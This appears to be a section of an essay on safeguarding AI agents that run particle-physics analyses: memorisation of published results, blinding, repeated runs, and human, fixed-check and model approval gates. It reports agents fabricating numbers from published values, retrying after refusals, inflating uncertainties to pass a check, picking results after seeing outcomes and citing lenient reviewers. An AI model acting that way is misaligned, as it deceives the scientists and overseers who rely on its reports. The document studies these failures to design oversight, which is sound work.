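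To measure how often models can give the right answer without doing the work, Ye and colleagues had seven models guess the results of 20 astrophysics papers without tools for running code. The models were right between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their test, but the models scored only 14% to 22% with the tools. OpenAI's o3 scored 16% with them and guessed correctly about 8% of the time without them, so guessing could account for roughly half of its score. Some of the correct guesses may have come from reasoning about the paper rather than from memory.

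*FIRE-Bench* (2026) found that agents did not do systematically better on papers published before their model's training data ended, once it compared tasks of similar difficulty. The test was coarse because the cutoff dates are approximate and the samples are small. Neither study suggests that agents get most of their results from memory. But JFC's agents mostly measured quantities like the mass of the Z boson, which is far better known than a typical number in an astrophysics paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that contamination is most serious for tests based on published papers, because models have very likely trained on them.

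Agents can also look up the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026) tested agents with web search on six sets of medical questions and found that leaked answers could raise scores by up to 4%. In one set, the web contained answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In JFC, the ALEPH agents could search a library of the experiment's own publications, and the protocol requires them to survey two or three published analyses before they start. Those papers explain which cuts and uncertainties are standard, but they also contain the results. One remedy is to mask the results. Ye and colleagues did this and improved their prompts, and they saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in their final runs.

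Another safeguard is to check where a number came from. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce signal predictions from published CMS searches. A language model then checked whether each submitted prediction came from a real simulation, and judged 6% of 364 runs to be fabricated. In some of these runs, the agent had selected no events and used published numbers instead. Most of the fabrication came from smaller or cheaper models. The check can catch a copied number, but it would probably miss an agent that adjusted its cuts until a real simulation gave the published number.

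Physicists also know the published values, and Klein and Roodman suspect that this influenced past measurements of the neutron lifetime. With a model, we can at least test what it recalls. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave a model the reference and main claim of a paper without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the paper if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value, and found that their overall results were largely robust. A random guess, spread evenly over a range of one standard deviation, would be that close 10% of the time, so a flag doesn't prove that the model remembered the paper. The test can run in a separate session, so the agent doing the analysis learns nothing from it, whereas asking a physicist which value they expect would remind them of it.

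### Hidden offsets and new measurements

A hidden offset makes an agent's memory of the published value much less useful. JFC's agents measured a Z mass of 91.164 GeV, and the published value is 91.1885. Suppose a service had secretly added 0.31 GeV to the result, so that the agents saw 91.474. Without knowing the offset, they could not tell whether their actual result was too high. They could still see that a tighter cut lowered the mass by 0.02 GeV, because the offset does not affect differences between results. The service would subtract the 0.31 GeV after the agents had frozen their method.

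Hiding the offset works only if nothing else reveals it. An agent with the real beam energies could fit the Z mass itself, so the service would have to shift those energies in the data files. But the real energies are in published papers, and an agent that noticed the mismatch could undo the shift.

An offset is unsuitable for a search that counts events, but the service can hide the true signal strength in simulated data. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) proposes freezing an agent's code and running it on many simulated CMS datasets with different hidden true values. Code that always returned a signal strength near 1 would fail when the true value was 0 or 3. Like any test on simulated data, this one would miss a background that nobody simulated.

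Researchers can also disguise what the data are about. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) replaces names with codes and compares the results with those from the original data, to measure how much the model's prior knowledge affects them. In *JockeyBench*, disguising the data lowered the scores of all four models for which it gives figures, but the disguise may have kept the models from using their knowledge of racing as well as from recalling outcomes. This approach would be awkward at the LHC, because an agent has to know which particles are muons to correct for how well the detector finds them.

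When a measurement is new, an agent has no published value to remember. After the Higgs study, the researchers asked their agent why the simulated detector changed the result, without suggesting an answer. The agent traced the largest part of the change to a requirement that muons have little other energy around them. It first considered explaining this by the distance to the nearest jet, but rejected that measure because for 37.5% of the muons the nearest "jet" was exactly zero distance away, meaning it contained the muon itself. The agent could not have copied this diagnosis from the original paper.

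A new measurement has no known answer to check it against. Moreno and colleagues believe JFC's agents produced the first measurement of the Lund jet plane in electron–positron collisions, but present it only as a candidate for others to verify. The agents had predictions from simulation programs and could still have steered the result towards an expected value, so new measurements need blinding too.

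### Restarts and parallel runs

Suppose there is no signal, but each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. The chance that at least one of five independent analyses reports a false signal is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who runs an agent five times and publishes only the most exciting result therefore has a false-positive rate of 23%, even if they report it as 5%.

Runs on the same data are correlated because they share most of their random fluctuations. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.9 between any two runs, which is about what they would have if they shared 90% of their events.

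| Number of runs | Chance of a false signal if the runs are independent | Chance with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 17% |

Agents can differ in more than event selection. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) compared many runs given the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate. In all three datasets, runs often produced different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

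The selected report can still look sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. Human analysts vary in a similar way. On a dataset that 42 human teams had already studied, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different political views.

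Repeating an analysis is much easier with agents, however. A physics group would need years to repeat a whole search five times, and many colleagues would know about it. One person could run five ten-hour agent analyses in parallel in a day without telling anyone. The five-sigma threshold gives particle physicists some protection, but weaker claims have much less. A hundred independent tries would raise the probability of a false discovery from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.87 × 10⁻⁵, which still corresponds to about 4.0 standard deviations.

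### What to count

Runs that use only simulation and control regions do not need to count as tries, because nobody can select among them by their outcome. A run counts once it has received anything from the signal region, including a 10% sample, which should be the same for all runs. For each run that counts, the log should record:

- the model, the prompt and the hash of the code
- which events the code used and what the service returned
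- who started the run, and which earlier results that person or the agent had seen
- how the run ended, even if it crashed or someone stopped it

JFC already keeps a log that agents can add to but should not delete from. However, each log covers a single analysis, so someone who started again in a new directory would also start a new log. The service that holds the data is better placed to count attempts, and it can enforce a limit. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the limit on attempts was part of the agent's instructions, and the actual number varied.

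An agent can also learn the result from a previous run's log. JFC's agents read about earlier failures to avoid repeating them, and an entry written after unblinding could include the signal strength. Unlike a physicist who has seen the result, a new agent without that log would be blind again. But the person who restarts the agent still knows the result and can change the prompt, so the restart has to count as another try.

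Parallel agents should not share a log or a working directory, at least until all of them have frozen their code. Teams of physicists are harder to keep apart because they meet and talk, and rumours can spread, as they did before the Higgs announcement.

If the team plans several runs, it can choose which one will give the main result before any of them reaches the signal region. Or it can require a false-positive rate of 1% from each of five runs, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 5%. In either case, it should publish the results of every run. If five runs on the same data give signal strengths between 0.3 and 1.6, readers can see how much the answer depends on the agents' choices.

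## Human and automated approval of an agent's analysis

A person, a program that runs fixed checks, or a language model could approve or reject an agent's request to run its frozen code on the signal region.

| | Person | Fixed checks | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Everything, but rarely has the time | Any number that someone has written a test for | The whole note, the code and the logs, if it has access |
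| Tends to miss | Details deep in a long note | Errors that nobody anticipated | Errors that the agent's own model would also make |
| May approve an unsound analysis because of | A fluent summary and a list of passes | Inflated uncertainties or a faulty test | Added caveats and repeated attempts |
| Who answers for a wrong approval | The person | Whoever chose the checks and thresholds | Nobody, unless a person agrees to |

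### How closely people read requests

Most measurements of human approval come from coding agents, which often ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

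Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default in its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The decline over a session is probably the most useful result for other kinds of review, because it compares testers under the same conditions.

An unblinding request comes once per analysis and concerns the whole method, so it is more like a plan than a command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes. This suggests that people review bigger decisions more carefully, although a user may also reject a sound plan because they want something else.

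Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to stop unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Its members had mostly chosen "ask" and then agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133.

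In a third group, a model reviewed the actions. Its block rate was about 6 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action themselves, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Evidently, whether people or models do better depends on the task and the number of requests. Yan's result also suggests that reviewers should write down their grounds for refusal before a request arrives, because people who postpone the decision tend to approve.

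Some approval requests do not give the reviewer enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and counts 31 in which the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. An unblinding request that lists "closure tests: pass" has the same fault. A reviewer can better judge how well the prediction matched the result if the request gives the numbers, such as "predicted 50 ± 6, found 58".

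A program should fill in such numbers from the frozen code, because a summary written by the agent will repeat the agent's misunderstandings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in automation, but a summary can mislead reviewers in the same way without any attack.

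An agent can also try again after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. If a flawed analysis in JFC has a 20% chance of approval on each attempt and the agent never fixes the flaw, the chance of approval within five attempts is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The approver should therefore see every earlier refusal and what the agent has changed since.

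*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes ways to find out. An organisation can record how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse. It can also submit proposals that contain a serious error, and block any resulting action. If reviewers approve these proposals, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the official rules allow. The same test would work for unblinding, using old analyses with a mistake deliberately added.

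### Days of reading for hours of computing

CMS took four months to review the three-boson paper. An agent that needs ten hours per analysis could complete nearly 300 in that time, one after another. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the four months also included reviewing the text of the paper and waiting for the team to answer questions. But agents can also run in parallel. Ten of them would produce 24 analyses a day, each with a note of 50 to 100 pages. At three minutes a page, reading one day's notes would take about 90 hours.

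Moreno and colleagues expect human review to become a bottleneck, which they consider a better constraint than a shortage of people to write code. That is true only if reviewers can make the agents wait, because otherwise the reviewers will skim. Moreno and colleagues write that experts who review JFC's reports only briefly typically cannot distinguish them from a junior graduate student's, and that an analysis with a subtle error may be worse than none because it gives people unearned confidence.

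In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues measured what a careful review of an agent's research involves. They took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

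The agents completed almost all the engineering without help, but both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", the problem blinding is meant to prevent. The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases matter less when the verdict is so clear. The more important limitation for an approval gate is that Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on the exact question, and each review took days.

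Less specialised reviewers are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Whoever approves an agent's Higgs analysis should therefore know that kind of measurement well, since a senior physicist from another field could easily miss problems that a convener would notice at once.

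### Passing a fixed check with a bad analysis

A program applies the same threshold to every analysis, however many it has already checked, but an agent can meet that threshold without fixing the problem the threshold is meant to detect.

Suppose the agent predicts 50 ± 6 background events in the validation region and finds 75. The count is 2.7 standard deviations above the prediction, so the analysis fails a check that allows at most two. The agent then doubles the uncertainty to ±12, which reduces the difference to 1.8 standard deviations. The analysis now passes, and the agent can describe the larger uncertainty as conservative.

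The prediction may still be wrong. If the background in the signal region is also 50% higher than predicted, at 30 events instead of 20, the search would find an excess of about 10 events even if there were no signal. That is the size of the expected signal. The larger uncertainty makes a false discovery less likely, but it also lowers the expected significance of a real signal from 1.8 to 1.4. The gate should therefore report every uncertainty that has grown since a failed check, and a person should ask why it grew.

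The agent should not write the checks that the gate relies on, because it may get them wrong, as JFC's agent did with its goodness-of-fit test. Whoever maintains the checks can plant errors in a copy of the analysis and confirm that the right check fails. This is quick to automate and can run for every request.

### What a reviewing model finds

A language model can look for problems that nobody has turned into a numerical test. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measures how often one succeeds. The study used machine-learning projects from two AI systems that carry out research, and covered four faults:

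- choosing an unsuitable standard test, such as one that is too easy
- letting the model train on its test data
- reporting only flattering measures of performance
- trying several versions on the test data and reporting the best

For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They planted some of the faults themselves. A reviewing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for one specified fault at a time. Given only the finished paper, it found 47% of the faults and raised a false alarm for 44% of the projects without the fault, which is hardly better than guessing. Given the code and logs as well, it found 78% and raised a false alarm for 30%.

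Suppose 20 out of 100 analyses have such a fault:

| | Paper only | Paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty analyses flagged | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound analyses flagged | 35 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Share of passed analyses that are faulty | 19% | 7% |

Approval based on the paper alone would be almost useless, because 20% of the analyses were already faulty before review. Access to the agent's log improved detection most for the two faults that concern how the agent used its data. When the agent had tried several versions and reported the best, detection rose from 32% to 67%. The log shows the discarded versions, which a paper can leave out.

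These results suggest that a reviewer who doesn't see the code and logs, such as JFC's physics reviewer, will miss a lot, so another reviewer should read both.

False alarms are also a problem. If the model checked a sound analysis for all four faults and its mistakes were independent, the analysis would pass all four checks only 23% of the time. The model dates from May 2025 and current ones would probably do better, but automatically refusing every flagged analysis would still likely block many good ones.

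The same study also tested whether seeing the outcome changes a model's choice. It gave the selection step of each of the two research systems five candidate projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data. It then reversed only the test results, so that the weakest candidate had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 never selected the weakest candidate before the reversal, but selected it 49% of the time afterwards. The other system's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Automated reviewers therefore need blinding as much as people do, and a gate should record their verdict before they see even a 10% sample.

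Models also have trouble conveying which faults matter. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders. For instance, a grader and the agent's own reviewer both complained that the traits under study appeared hand-picked. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, answering even fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

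The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. An agent should therefore have no influence over which reviews the approver sees.

The agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. This was correct, since both papers deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

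Moreno and colleagues note that collaborations keep their internal reviews private, so models have probably not learned from them which mistakes experienced reviewers look for. To address this, ATLAS and CMS could give a reviewing model access to their records of past reviews.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

More reviewers help only if they miss different errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of errors (0.3³). If they mostly miss the same errors, that figure rises to nearly 30%.

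A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose 20% of errors are ones that no reviewer would notice, and each reviewer misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125).

| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | Some shared blind spots | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% | 30% |

In the middle column, seven more reviewers barely reduce the joint miss rate. One more reviewer who also misses 30%, but has different blind spots, would cut the first three reviewers' joint miss rate from 20% to 6%.

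Different language models make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. These are exam-style questions with few possible wrong answers, so the figures do not apply directly to a review of an analysis, but they do make it a poor assumption that different models err independently.

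For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A gate can use this by following up on every serious objection, even if only one reviewer raises it, instead of holding a vote, but this causes more false alarms. If three reviewers each independently flag 30% of sound analyses, 66% of sound analyses will be flagged by at least one of them (1 − 0.7³).

In JFC, an arbiter that runs on the same model as the reviewers then decides which objections are right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when two outside sources are wrong equally often, a model adopts more errors from the one whose mistakes resemble its own. An arbiter may therefore find a reviewer most convincing when both are wrong in the same way.

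People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding the testers to the classifier would have increased the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A person who approves requests without reading them carefully adds almost nothing to an automated check. A mixed gate therefore needs a person who reads the parts that the program and the model cannot judge.

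### Who answers for the decision

Unlike the conveners and committee members at ATLAS and CMS, a program or model has no reputation to lose. A convener who adopts its verdict has to answer for that verdict. With fixed checks, the people who chose the thresholds are partly responsible, but they may never have seen the analysis.

CERN takes a similar position in its general principles for AI, from November 2025. The principles apply to CERN personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities, including many ATLAS and CMS physicists. Users must document and communicate when and how they use AI, and its use "must not displace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". CERN also has an AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, meant to give its management a framework for governance and accountability.

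These rules apply to the laboratory in general. Neither ATLAS nor CMS seems to have published a policy on reviewing analyses made by AI agents. CERN's *ATLAS PUB Notes*, a list of the collaboration's public notes, includes three policies from February 2026, on software, data preservation, and outside physicists' access to data, but none has AI in its title. This is weak evidence, because either collaboration could have rules for AI on its internal pages.

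Moreno and colleagues call on collaborations to write such rules. They suggest that reviewers could require an independent reimplementation of the main results, compare the agent's selection with published ones, and automatically test its code against analyses known to be correct.

### What to leave to a person

Automated review is fast enough to examine every version of an analysis, including the code that a busy person would skip. It is also more consistent, since Anthropic's classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long a session lasted. Its error rate is easier to measure too, because nobody could test a convener with hundreds of flawed analyses. Apollo Research, a British company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic improved it in response. Among attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the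 earlier version had missed.

The reasons to keep the final decision human are stronger. A wrong refusal wastes some computing time and perhaps delays the analysis by a few days, but nobody can hide the result again after a wrong approval. The decision also depends on which of many objections would change the result, and the AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues conveyed that poorly. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* explicitly does not claim that an agent can certify a complete analysis, choose all the relevant uncertainties or replace a collaboration's review. Even Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

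A tired or hurried person may still make a worse decision than a model. Programs and models should be able to send an analysis back, but only a person with enough time should be able to approve it. Because models raise many false alarms, that person must also be able to overrule them.

### A procedure for a mixed gate

The following procedure assumes that a separate service holds the signal-region data and runs only approved code.

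1. Before the agent starts, name an approver who knows this kind of measurement and isn't running the agent. The approver writes down the grounds for refusal and says how many requests they can review in a week. Further requests wait.

2. Freeze the selection, the background method, the uncertainties and any trained classifier, along with the code and its settings. The frozen plan also lists what the service will return, which checks will follow unblinding, and what happens if one of them fails.

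3. Run the fixed checks outside the agent's control. They should rebuild the numbers in the note from the frozen code and repeat the closure, validation, injection and goodness-of-fit tests. They should also plant an error in a copy to confirm that the tests can fail. If the numbers don't match or a test cannot fail, the analysis goes back without taking up the approver's time.

4. Give the note, code and logs to at least two different models, in separate sessions and without any signal-region results. Each lists the few problems most likely to change the result and estimates the effect on the signal strength. The approver receives all of these lists directly, and the agent may reply but not edit them.

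5. The approver reads the parts that need judgement:

   - the plots of the control and validation regions
   - the ranking of uncertainties, and the reason for any that the agent assumed instead of measuring, such as the ±35% on the top-quark background in JFC's Higgs analysis
   - the models' objections and the agent's replies
   - every failed check, every earlier refusal and what changed afterwards

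The approver also recalculates at least one important number by hand, such as the estimate of 20 background events from the 400 events in the control region. All this happens before anyone opens a 10% sample.

6. Refuse if a serious objection has no convincing answer, if an uncertainty grew after a failed check without a physical reason, or if the log has gaps. Also refuse if the approver hasn't had time to read the material. A passed checklist is not a reason to approve if the approver cannot explain where the background estimate comes from.

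7. Approve one version of the code for a stated number of runs, and record the approver's name and reasons. If the plan includes a 10% sample, open it first. The approver then confirms that it shows no gross error before the service runs the same code on the rest.

8. Reopen the review if anyone changes the frozen code or plan, if a planned check fails after unblinding, or if it turns out that the agent or the person running it saw the signal region early. For a correction after unblinding, ask a physicist who doesn't know the result to judge the new method without being told which way it moves the signal strength. Publish the results from before and after the correction, even if that physicist agrees with it.
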